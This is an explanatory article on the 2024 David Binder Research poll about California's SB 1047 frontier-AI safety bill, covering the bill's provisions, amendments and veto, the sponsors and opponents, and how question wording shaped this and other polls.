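# The David Binder Research poll of California voters on SB 1047 (2024)

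## The bill, the sponsor and the pollster

In May 2024 a polling firm, David Binder Research, interviewed 800 likely California voters about a proposal to make companies test their most powerful AI systems for dangers before releasing them. The proposal was a brief description of Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that was then promoting the bill in the California legislature, paid for the survey. The *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) reported that 77% of the voters supported the proposal. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Opponents and supporters of the bill also published other polls with different wording.

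### What the bill would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. Frontier models are among the most capable of their time. The bill applied to very few AI developers. Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model was a "covered model" only if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and that much computing power cost over $100 million at average cloud prices. The same rules applied to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model, meaning adapted it by further training, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. The June 2024 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), described the targets as models "so advanced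 that they are not yet known to exist".

The bill addressed catastrophes, which it called "critical harm". The definition covered the use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that caused mass casualties, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did what would be a crime if a person did it, along with other harms of comparable severity. It did not cover everyday complaints about AI, such as biased decisions, lost jobs or breaches of privacy, or harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

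Before training a model, a developer had to put protections in place against theft and misuse, be able to carry out a "full shutdown", and write a safety and security protocol. The shutdown duty covered only models and copies under the developer's control, a limit that mattered to companies that release models for anyone to download. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms, how it would guard against them, and under what conditions it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions for such things as trade secrets, and send a copy to the state's Attorney General.

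Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place, and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

From January 2026, developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have signed an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. Employees who took their concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner would have been protected from retaliation. The Attorney General would have enforced the law and could have sued for damages and court orders. If a violation caused death, injury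 or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for a later violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those penalties would have been up to $10 million and $30 million.

The bill would also have required companies that run large computing clusters to identify customers who used enough capacity to train a covered model. A state consortium would have drawn up plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access to AI research.

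### How the bill changed between the poll and the veto

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. Opposition in the legislature came late, according to the vote counts in the official history, which the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy reproduces in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Senate passed the bill 32–1 on 21 May, the fourth of the five days on which David Binder Research interviewed voters. No Assembly committee member voted against it until July. The Assembly's appropriations committee split 11–3 on 15 August, the full Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30–9 the next day. Two press releases from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, give the last two votes as 49–15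 and 29–9, and some later accounts repeat those figures.

The bill's text in May was in several ways harsher than the one that reached Newsom. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), written for an April hearing, a developer had to decide before training whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability. It had to certify that decision, under penalty of perjury, to a new regulator called the Frontier Model Division. A developer that could not exclude the possibility had to follow a list of safeguards. The bill also covered any model above 10^26 operations, or of similar performance, regardless of cost.

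The $100 million test first appeared in the 5 June amendments to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), two weeks after the interviews ended. The amendments also replaced the requirement to exclude a possibility with a requirement for "reasonable assurance", and added that this did not mean full or practical certainty.

The larger concessions came in August. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude, had written to the legislature in July proposing that the state hold companies responsible for catastrophes they cause and give up enforcement before any harm occurs. Wiener adopted part of this proposal. The Los Angeles Times reported in *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) that the changes dropped the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division and altered the legal standard that developers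 had to meet. The new standard was "reasonable care", the ordinary negligence test of what a sensible person would have done in the same position. Because this standard judged how the developer behaved, a careful company whose model did harm anyway was in a stronger legal position than under the earlier wording, which required an assurance about the result. The amendments also limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent threat.

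| | During the poll, 18–22 May | As passed, 28–29 August |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million |
| Legal standard | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | "Reasonable care" against unreasonable risk |
| Company's certificate | Under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, no perjury penalty |
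| New state body | Frontier Model Division | Board of Frontier Models, with nine members |
| Outside audits | Where appropriate | Every year from 2026 |

The audit rule grew stricter, as the last row shows. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division but kept a smaller body, the Board of Frontier Models, which would have approved the regulations of an existing state agency. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, who opposed the bill, told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments looked "more about optics than substance". The dates matter when comparing polls, because pollsters could truthfully tell voters that the bill created a new regulatory division and exposed executives to perjury charges only until the middle of August.

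### The veto

Newsom's main objection was to the thresholds. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and would apply strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model. He wanted any such law to rest on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

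He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and said a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. He did not mention public opinion or polls in the message.

The objection about size describes the bill accurately. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the threshold for computing power, but the $100 million floor would have stayed. Only a new law could have brought a cheaper model under the act, however strong the evidence that it was dangerous. That may not have been a defect, because Wiener's side had put the floor there to reassure small companies. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, which draws on anonymous supporters of the bill, called Newsom's stated reasons insincere because nobody in the fight had asked for tougher rules on small models. The post attributed the veto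 to wealthy technology investors with influence over Newsom. This is the losing side's guess at his motive, and the post bases it on political connections and lobbying, not on direct evidence of why he vetoed the bill.

On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). In September 2025 he signed a narrower law, SB 53. According to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, SB 53 follows the recommendations of an expert group Newsom had convened, requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, and protects whistleblowers.

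### Who wanted the bill, and who fought it

In California, a bill's "sponsor" is an outside group that formally backs it and helps shape it, while the legislator who carries it is its "author". SB 1047 had three sponsors. Encode Justice is a youth organisation that teenagers founded to campaign on AI. Economic Security California Action belongs to the progressive left and, according to the Astral Codex Ten post, supplied the idea of CalCompute. The third sponsor paid for the May poll.

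The Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes itself as a nonpartisan advocacy organization. It is a 501(c)(4), a US tax category for nonprofits whose main activity may be lobbying, and it shares its name with the Center for AI Safety, which the researcher Dan Hendrycks leads. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*, a nonprofit database entry, dates its formation to July 2023 and lists two employees and revenue of $718,870 for that year. The group was about ten months old when it commissioned the survey, and a high level of support would clearly help it argue for the bill. On the day of the Assembly vote, Nathan Calvin, the group's senior policy counsel, said in Wiener's press release that "the vast majority of Californians support this bill".

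The organised opposition came from business. The Assembly privacy committee listed the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, as opponents. Meta, the owner of Facebook, warned of damage to innovation and above all to open-source AI, meaning models that others may download and build on. In August, eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom asking him to veto the bill if it passed. According to Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI, Google, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed the bill, while Elon Musk's company xAI supported it and Anthropic came to favour it after the amendments.

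Some critics complained instead that the bill focused on remote disasters and neglected present problems such as misinformation. The committee's staff disputed the charge that the bill was burdensome. They wrote that its requirements were "not onerous", since it set up no licensing regime and its risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. That answer leaves open how much a company would have to spend to prove it had taken reasonable care, which was much of what worried the industry.

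### The pollster and its terms

David Binder Research has worked for political, government and private clients for more than 25 years. It lists election campaigns, nonprofits, foundations, advocacy organizations and companies among them, and its work covers subjects from health care to guns. The firm also advertises its "messaging work" for ballot initiatives and candidates, which involves finding the words that win voters over. This mix is common in American political polling, so the firm knows well how much people's answers can depend on how an issue is described.

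The survey covered likely voters. David Binder Research chose them by their past voting, using the voter file (the record of who is registered and which elections each person has voted in), and then asked screening questions about the November 2024 election. The results therefore describe the expected electorate and include few or no Californians who are not citizens or who seldom vote.

The firm gave a margin of error of ±3.5 percentage points, meaning that chance in drawing the sample should move a result by no more than that 95 times in 100. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a true share *p*, the margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 800 people and an even split, where the margin is widest, it comes to 1.96 × √(0.25/800), or about 0.035. The true margin is usually somewhat larger because real polls are not simple random samples. Some kinds of people are harder to reach,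 and pollsters weight the answers to compensate. The margin also leaves out errors that don't come from chance. A slanted question, or a tendency for people with one opinion to agree more readily to an interview, can shift a result by far more than 3.5 points, and a larger sample would not correct either problem.

Pollsters publish their results as toplines and crosstabs. Toplines are the overall answers to each question, ideally with the question's exact wording. Crosstabs split those answers by group, such as party, age or ethnicity. Each group has a wider margin of error than the whole sample, about ±7 points for 200 people and ±10 for 100. David Binder Research's summary gives support by party and ethnic group but not the number of people in each, so readers cannot work out the margins of error for those figures.

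## What voters were asked and how they answered

### The interviews

David Binder Research interviewed the 800 voters in English or Spanish between 18 and 22 May 2024, by mobile phone, landline and online. For the online interviews, it emailed or texted links to people using contact details from the voter file, whereas many internet polls use panels of people who have signed up to answer surveys. Using the voter file gave the firm more control over whom it approached and let it check people's voting records without relying on their memory. People could still decline to respond, and the firm has not published its response rate or the number of people who answered by each method.

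The interviews took place in spring, but the result mostly circulated later. The Los Angeles Times mentioned it in June, the online copy of the pollster's summary is timestamped 15 July, and the bill's supporters were still quoting the result on the day of the veto. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists the 16 May version of the bill as current during the interviews and the next version as dated 5 June. The May text is therefore the fair one to compare with the poll's description of the bill.

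### The description and the bill

The description had three sentences. Neither it nor the rest of the pollster's summary mentions SB 1047 by name or number.

Voters were first told that the proposal would apply to "California companies developing the next generation of most powerful AI systems", which would have to test those systems for safety risks before release. The bill was not limited to Californian companies. The April version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) defined a developer as anyone who created, owned or was otherwise responsible for a model.

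"Most powerful" was a reasonable summary of the threshold of 10^26 operations, but the spring text also covered any model that performed about as well as one trained with that much computing power in 2024. As training methods improved, cheaper models would have reached that level, so the bill could eventually have covered models that were no longer among the most powerful. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, thezvi, a blogger who favoured the bill, regretted losing this feature in June, though he noted that a developer whose model was behind the leaders could have claimed an exemption from most duties.

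The description gave no cost threshold, but neither did the bill until June. Voters heard about tests before release, but the bill imposed duties on developers before they began training a model, and barred them from starting if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

The second sentence said that if testing showed a system could be used to cause "catastrophic harm to society", the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards". Its examples were disrupting the financial system, shutting down the power grid and creating biological weapons. The bill listed biological weapons by name. The other two examples fit its clause on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which it defined broadly enough to include systems vital to economic security. The bill counted only harms that would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. All three examples involve people misusing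 AI. The description left out that the bill also covered serious harm by a model acting on its own, a possibility some voters might have found far-fetched.

The phrase "reasonable safeguards" comes almost directly from the bill, but the description changed the condition for requiring them. Voters heard that a company had to add safeguards if its tests found a danger, whereas the bill's May text required them unless the company could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a danger. A company with inconclusive test results would therefore have needed safeguards under the bill but not under the description. The campaign explained the bill the same way. Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, speaking alongside Wiener at a public event, said that companies would need safeguards if they found extreme risks, according to Transformer's *Wiener*, an article on an AI news site. The poll's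 description also omitted the bill's ban on releasing a model while an unreasonable risk remained.

According to the last sentence, a company that failed to test or to adopt safeguards "could be held accountable by the Attorney General of California". That could mean anything from a warning letter to a ruinous lawsuit. Under the California Legislature's June text, the Attorney General could have asked a court to award damages or to order a model shut down or even deleted. In the May wording, which the June text also shows, the maximum civil penalties were 10% and 30% of the total cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and not just of the cost of computing power.

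The description also left out the Frontier Model Division, the fees it could charge developers, the certificates under penalty of perjury and the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. Mentioning some of these might have reduced support, especially among people who dislike new state agencies. Mentioning the bill's protection for whistleblowers and its public computing cluster for researchers, which were also omitted, would probably have increased support, because both are easy to like. The omission of compulsory outside audits, which would start in 2028, matters little because the California Assembly's privacy committee did not propose them until June.

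Most importantly, the description left out any argument against the proposal. In May, critics were already warning that the bill would burden start-ups and discourage companies from releasing open models. Voters heard none of this, while the three disasters in the second sentence gave them an argument in favour, so the description was one-sided. Most of what it included was accurate, but it presented the bill's aims vividly and the obligations on companies in the mildest terms available.

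### The answers

| Subject | Published result |
|---|---|
| The proposal as described | 77% support, including 55% who strongly support it |
| The same, by party | Democrats 82%, independents 73%, Republicans 73% |
| The proposal after more information | 82% support |
| The same, by ethnic group | White 82%, Latino 83%, Asian American and Pacific Islander 87%, African American 82% |
| Companies developing AI to focus adequately on safety | 66% distrust them, 25% trust them, 10% unsure |
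| AI safety regulations as a priority for California | 86% important, including 61% very important |

The 55% who strongly supported the proposal are in some ways a more informative figure than the 77% who supported it overall. People who have never thought about a subject often give mild approval to an idea that sounds sensible, and 22% of voters supported the proposal without supporting it strongly. But voters can strongly support a description they have just heard without having a settled opinion about the bill, and the firm did not report how many had heard of SB 1047.

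Support was high in every party. Republican support was nine points lower than Democratic support and no lower than support among independents, which is unusual for a proposal to regulate business. The figures for ethnic groups are harder to compare with the rest because they come from the second question, which voters answered after hearing more about the bill. The firm published no ethnic breakdown for the first question and no exact party figures for the second, reporting only that support grew by "a few percentage points" in each party.

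David Binder Research exaggerated one result in its introduction, where it wrote that "the vast majority of voters" considered action by California "a very high priority". Its figure for "very important" was 61%, which is a clear majority but not a vast one. The 86% figure also includes people who thought regulation was important but not very important.

### How much chance could matter

The firm's margin of error of ±3.5 points applies to an even split. For the 77% who supported the bill as described, the margin is about 2.9 points (1.96 × √(0.77 × 0.23/800)), so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 74% to 80%.

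That range is probably a little too narrow, because the published ±3.5 seems to include no allowance for weighting. Weighting can widen a margin considerably. In the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute's July poll, *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, the margin was ±5.2 points for 1,000 voters, compared with ±3.1 from the simple formula. The same proportional increase would widen David Binder Research's margin at 77% to about 4.9 points. Support for the description would still be at least 72%, so sampling error cannot account for the majority.

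Sampling error is larger for the smaller groups, and only the number of Democrats can be roughly estimated. If every voter was a Democrat, an independent or a Republican, Democrats must have made up about 44% of the sample for 82% among Democrats and 73% among the others to average 77%. Since the published percentages are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from a third to 56%. The split between independents and Republicans is unknown.

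If the poll included 350 Democrats and 200 Republicans, the margin of error for Republican support would be about ±6 points. The margin for the nine-point gap between the parties would be more than seven points, so the real gap could be as small as two points or as large as sixteen. The ethnic groups may be smaller still. With 50 African American voters, the margin on their 82% would be about ±11 points. The firm marked the African American results "small sample size" in *DBR Polling Data On Surveillance* (2019), another survey of 800 likely California voters, but gave no such warning in 2024.

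### Support after more information

After voters first answered, interviewers told them about the proposal's "core provisions" and asked again. Support rose from 77% to 82%, a net gain of about 40 people. Because the same people answered both times, the rise is probably not due to chance alone. If 40 people had moved to support and nobody had moved away, the margin of error on the change would be about 1.5 points.

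The rise is weak evidence that informed Californians would support the bill. The firm has not published the information it gave respondents, and its summary mentions no opposing arguments. Learning about a proposal from its supporters differs from following a political campaign, where voters also hear from opponents. People who have just approved of an idea may also want to stay consistent when asked about it again, or may guess that the new details are meant to impress them.

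The survey also lacked a comparison group. David Binder Research could have asked a random half of the sample the question twice with no new information in between, to separate the effect of the information from the effect of repeating the question. Better still, it could have given one group the case for the bill and another the arguments of both sides.

The second answer has some value because it shows that the extra details did not put many people off, as details sometimes do. But if those details left out the new regulator and the perjury penalty, the 82% does not show how voters would have reacted to either.

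### What the firm did not publish

The most serious gap in the published results is the missing share of voters who opposed the proposal. The 23% who did not support it could have been mostly opponents or mostly people with no opinion, which are very different political situations. The firm published the unsure share for the question about trust, so it presumably had the same figure here. In its 2019 surveillance survey, it reported both agreement and disagreement. For example, 12% of Democrats agreed that the government should be able to track people using biometric information, and 87% disagreed.

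The summary includes the description of the proposal but not the question that followed it, the answer choices or the order of the questions. Question order can change results. If interviewers first asked whether technology companies could be trusted with safety, some voters would have had untrustworthy companies in mind when they heard the proposal. If the trust question came later, the description of AI disasters could have increased distrust. The firm also did not explain how it weighted the answers, and the text of the summary does not name the client who paid for the survey.

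The questionnaire, toplines and crosstabs for the May survey don't appear to be online. Other groups released more about their polls on the same bill. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute published toplines and crosstabs for its July poll, and its *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* lists the characteristics used for weighting. Economic Security Project Action published the question and toplines from YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), a national poll that reused nearly the same description. Private polls are often released as short summaries, and the unpublished material may contain nothing unfavorable to the client. Without it, outsiders can't check whether the client selected the results fairly.

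### How the press and the campaign retold it

In June, the Los Angeles Times described the result as support for safety testing, which was close to what the poll had asked. The campaign for the bill made broader claims. By the time the bill reached Newsom, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener was describing polls as showing "overwhelming, bipartisan support of SB 1047 among the public". *Governor Newsom*, a Change.org petition to the governor dated 6 September, stated that 77% of California voters "back SB 1047", and that even more did so after hearing details.

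Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), a press release of 18 September, made similar changes. It reported 77% of California voters as "favoring the bill" and described the 66% who distrusted AI companies as "over two-thirds", although 66% is slightly less than two-thirds. It also said that voters did not trust companies to focus on safety "without government partnership", a condition that does not appear in the pollster's summary. The numerical error is trivial, but the added condition makes a general distrust of companies sound like a demand for government involvement.

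On the day of the veto, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, the bill's sponsors, expanded the claim again. Their release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), listed "77% of California voters" as members of a "broad bipartisan coalition", alongside unions, academics and Hollywood artists. Agreeing with a description in a survey is not the same as joining a coalition. In the same release, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice named the financial system, the power grid and biological weapons in the same order as the poll and in almost the same words. The pollster may have borrowed the campaign's language, or the campaign may have adopted language that had polled well. In either case, voters had responded to a description very much like the campaign's message.

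By September supporters were also applying the May answers to an amended bill, though the final text matched the poll's description better than the May version did. The August amendments dropped the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty, neither of which the poll had mentioned. According to Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, they also let developers specify their tests before release instead of before training, which is closer to what voters had heard. Voters had still not heard the bill's name or the case against it.

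## Other polls on the bill and the effect of wording

Between July and September 2024, other groups ran at least six polls on SB 1047, and support for the bill ranged from 28% to 78%. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulating AI, ran four of them. It wrote the last one with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill who worked at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. YouGov ran a national poll for Economic Security Project Action, which describes itself as a co-sponsor of the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce commissioned a poll from the firm Bold Decision. When the interviews began, the Chamber was leading a coalition of business groups against the bill (CalChamber, 2024).

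| Sponsor | Dates (2024) | Sample | Description of the bill | Support | Oppose | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 18–22 May | 800 likely California voters, phone and online | One-sided, favourable | 77% | Not published | Not published |
| AIPI | 9 July | 1,000 California voters, online | Two-sided | 59% | 20% | 22% |
| AIPI | 4–5 August | 1,000 California voters, online | Probably two-sided | 65% | 25% | 10% |
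| California Chamber of Commerce | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters, online | One-sided, hostile | 28% | 46% | 26% (neutral) |
| AIPI | Late August | California voters | Probably two-sided | 70% | – | – |
| Economic Security Project Action | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered US voters, online | One-sided, favourable | 78% | 12% | 10% |
| AIPI with Dean Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters, online | Two-sided | 62% | 25% | 13% |

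For AIPI's early August and September polls, the unsure figure is what remains after support and opposition.

### The same description, asked nationally

YouGov showed people almost the same three sentences that David Binder Research had used in May. It changed "the proposal" to "the bill" and added an opening sentence saying that the California legislature had recently passed a bill to regulate AI and that the bill could have national effects. Again, voters saw neither the bill's name nor any argument against it. Support was 78%, including 54% strong support, compared with 77% and 55% in May.

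The two firms got nearly the same answer with different methods, almost four months apart, so the May result is unlikely to have come from an odd sample. YouGov's result adds little evidence about Californians, who make up only about one in nine Americans. David Binder Research did not break down the answers of 23% of voters. If those voters resembled YouGov's respondents, they were split about evenly between opponents and people with no opinion.

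The sponsor's press release led with 80% support, a figure from a second question on whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill. YouGov's toplines show no "not sure" answers to that question. Support rose from 78% on the first question to 80% on the second, while opposition rose from 12% to 20%. Most of the people who had been unsure probably chose rejection when they had to choose.

AIPI had asked Californians a similar question in July but let them say they were unsure. 52% wanted Newsom to sign the bill, 14% wanted a veto and 34% were unsure. Among those who chose a side, 79% wanted him to sign, so much of the difference between AIPI's 52% and YouGov's 80% may come from the answer choices. Few readers of the coverage would have known that the choices differed. The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in The Guardian that 80% of Americans thought Newsom should sign, although YouGov had interviewed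 only registered voters. Fortune (2024), reporting on the veto, put the YouGov result at "nearly 80% of voters".

The same press release cited 75% support for SB 1047 among Latino voters in a poll by the Latino Community Foundation. Neither of the two charities that funded the poll sponsored the bill, so in principle it is a useful outside check. But the foundation's announcement, Latino Community Foundation (2024), reports general attitudes to AI from 902 interviews and does not mention SB 1047, so it does not show whether those voters heard a case against the bill.

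### AIPI's polls with arguments from both sides

Press accounts of AIPI's polls tend to quote only the opening of the main question, which describes SB 1047 as requiring safety tests and making developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they "did not take appropriate precautions". On its own, that part is as favourable as the May description.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published the full July question in its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). After the opening, voters read that supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons, and then that opponents expected the bill to harm innovation, push companies out of California and hit small and open-source developers hardest. The opposing case was at least as long as the supporting one, but AIPI also wrote in it that opponents accused supporters of "fear mongering", which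 some voters may have found off-putting.

Of the voters polled, 59% supported the bill and 20% opposed it. The Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) called this "broad and overwhelming support". Supporters outnumbered opponents by almost three to one, but about two in five voters did not support the bill.

The July respondents became less committed as the questions came closer to an actual decision. 59% supported the bill, 52% wanted Newsom to sign it, and 47% wanted their own legislators to vote for it. The share who were unsure rose as well, at 22%, 34% and 38% respectively. The same people answered all three questions on the same day, so only the questions and their order can explain the differences.

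AIPI also asked about individual provisions. Requiring companies to test large models for catastrophic capabilities, the part of the bill closest to the May description, had 67% support, with 11% opposed and 22% unsure. AIPI's press release gave 73%, but the toplines and the crosstabs from the Future of Life Institute both show 67%. The release's 73%, and its 70% among technology workers, match the results for emergency shutdown. Creating the Frontier Model Division was the least popular provision, at 53%, followed by the public computing cluster at 54%, with 35% unsure. Support for the cluster was surprisingly low for a provision that sounds easy to like, which suggests that mentioning it in May might not have helped.

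In early August, AIPI reported 65% support and 25% opposition. Its press release, *Poll*, does not include the question. The 70% figure in the release is the share who agreed more with supporters' arguments. The 70% support in the table comes from a later survey, which Lovely reported in The American Prospect on 28 August. He quoted only the opening of that survey's question, which is identical to the opening of the July question. A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told him that the survey at least tried "to present balanced arguments", so the question probably went on to give both sides' arguments.

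The early August survey also tested changes that Anthropic had proposed. Voters wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division by 56% to 16%. 69% wanted the state to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, while 17% preferred Anthropic's approach of holding companies liable afterwards. Ten days later, Wiener dropped the division and narrowed the penalties.

Lovely wrote in The Guardian that support in polls with arguments on both sides had risen over time. The six-point rise between AIPI's two polls, from 59% to 65%, is too small to establish that. The polls had margins of error of 5.2 and 4.9 points, so the margin for the difference between them is √(5.2² + 4.9²), or about 7.1 points.

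Opposition also rose, from 20% to 25%, while the unsure share fell by half. Among people who gave an opinion, support fell from 75% to 72%. More voters may have made up their minds as the bill became better known, or AIPI may have reached a more opinionated sample. The 11-point rise from July to late August is probably too large to be chance if the later poll had a similar margin of error. But support fell back to 62% in September, when AIPI used a new question.

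### The poll written with an opponent

AIPI developed the questions for that September poll with Ball, in response to criticism of earlier surveys. The first question named the bill and listed safety protocols, audits, certificates of compliance, lawsuits by the Attorney General and "a new state board". It then gave the opponents' argument that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, followed by the supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons. It gave voters far more information than the May description about what companies would have to do, but left out one of the industry's main complaints, that the bill would drive companies out of the state.

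On the first question, 62% were in favour and 25% against, with majorities of Democrats (68%), independents (58%) and Republicans (53%) in favour. Supporters of the bill usually cite only this result. The Guardian article and the Astral Codex Ten post, *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, both leave out the later questions, where the lead was smaller.

The next question added two opposing arguments, that lawmakers should deal with AI's current harms and that long-term risks were a matter for the national government. On this question, 54% of voters sided with supporters and 28% with opponents. Voters then read who was on each side. The supporters included most of the legislature, the Los Angeles Times, Elon Musk, a large union and two pioneers of AI research, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The critics included Nancy Pelosi, London Breed, who was then mayor of San Francisco, and many start-ups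 and investors. After voters saw those names and another round of arguments, the supporters' lead shrank, with 48% siding with them, 33% with the critics and 19% unsure.

Support for the bill fell most among Democrats, from 68% on the first question to 50%. Among Republicans, it fell from 53% to 47%. Party loyalty probably explains some of this, since two of the critics named were prominent Democrats and one of the supporters was Musk. However, the poll cannot separate the effect of the names from that of the arguments presented with them, and voters would have heard both in a real campaign.

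Asked who should regulate AI, 47% thought California should take the lead if Congress did nothing, and 34% thought only the federal government should act. In the Chamber's poll, 51% said AI policy was best handled at the federal level and 25% at the state level, but the question did not ask what should happen if Congress failed to act. The results do not necessarily conflict, because a voter who would prefer a national law could reasonably give the federal answer in the Chamber's poll and the Californian answer in the other.

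### The Chamber of Commerce poll

*California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reports the results of the Chamber's poll, conducted by Bold Decision. Before asking about SB 1047, the firm told voters that AI could bring $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years to California, which has about 39 million people. It then asked how important it was for California to lead the AI industry, and 80% said very or somewhat important.

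Next, voters read that SB 1047 would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed". They also read that small startups could be fined tens of millions of dollars for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats", and that some people expected companies to leave California as a result. The question did not mention safety tests, catastrophes or any reason for the bill. After reading this, 28% supported the bill, 46% opposed it and 26% were neutral.

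The claim about a new agency was partly true at the time. The Frontier Model Division was still in the bill during the interviews and was not removed until 15 August. But its main job would have been to oversee developers' compliance. Developers would have written their own safety protocols, so the claim that the agency would have decided how they could build models was exaggerated.

The claim about startups was misleading. The $100 million threshold had been in the bill since June, and Lovely reported that no known model was estimated to have cost that much to train. Some startups do raise enough money to train such a model, but nobody would normally call them small. The bill did allow fines of tens of millions of dollars, but these were for breaking duties in the bill, in a case brought by the Attorney General, not for ignoring an official's orders.

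Lovely's own rebuttal got the timing slightly wrong. He wrote that the Attorney General could sue only over harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but the August amendments added that limit after the interviews. The Chamber's timing was a bigger problem, because it was promoting the poll just before the final votes at the end of August, about two weeks after the amendments had removed the agency mentioned in the poll question.

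Rosenblatt also claimed that voters "express great concern" that bills like SB 1047 would hamper innovation and cost jobs. None of the five published questions asked about that. Some voters opposed the bill after reading this argument in the question, but they did not raise the concern themselves. CalChamber made the argument at greater length in *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024), based on a consultant's prediction that substantial parts of California's AI industry would close or move away. Researchers at leading AI companies told Lovely that this was nonsense.

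### Was it a push poll?

Wiener called the Chamber's question the "most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen" and said it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". Teri Olle of Economic Security California, another sponsor of the bill, called the poll "questionable at best and devious at worst". The strategist who had no connection to the bill also called it a push question and was surprised that only 46% opposed the bill after reading the question. The Chamber's Denise Davis replied that the question came directly from the bill's language and pointed to the text on penalties. Her reply addresses the complaint about fines in general but not the one about small startups.

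Pollsters use "push poll" more narrowly. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2022) defines it as telemarketing disguised as research, in which callers try to persuade large numbers of voters instead of measuring what they think. Typical signs are thousands of calls, only a few questions, and a missing or false firm name. The *Statement on Push Polling* from the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) adds that the calls usually last 30 to 60 seconds. Mark Mellman, a Democratic pollster, told Roll Call (2017) that the profession "has long had a consensus" on the term and that private definitions make it hard to communicate.

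The Chamber's survey was not a push poll by that definition. Bold Decision identified itself as the pollster and interviewed 1,005 people, which is far too few to sway an election and within the 400 to 1,500 that AAPOR considers usual for a genuine survey. The survey looks more like message testing, in which campaigns try out arguments on a sample of voters to see which ones work. AAPOR considers message testing legitimate but holds it to the same standards as any other poll, including that it not contain false or misleading statements. The Chamber's question does not meet that standard because of its statement about startups.

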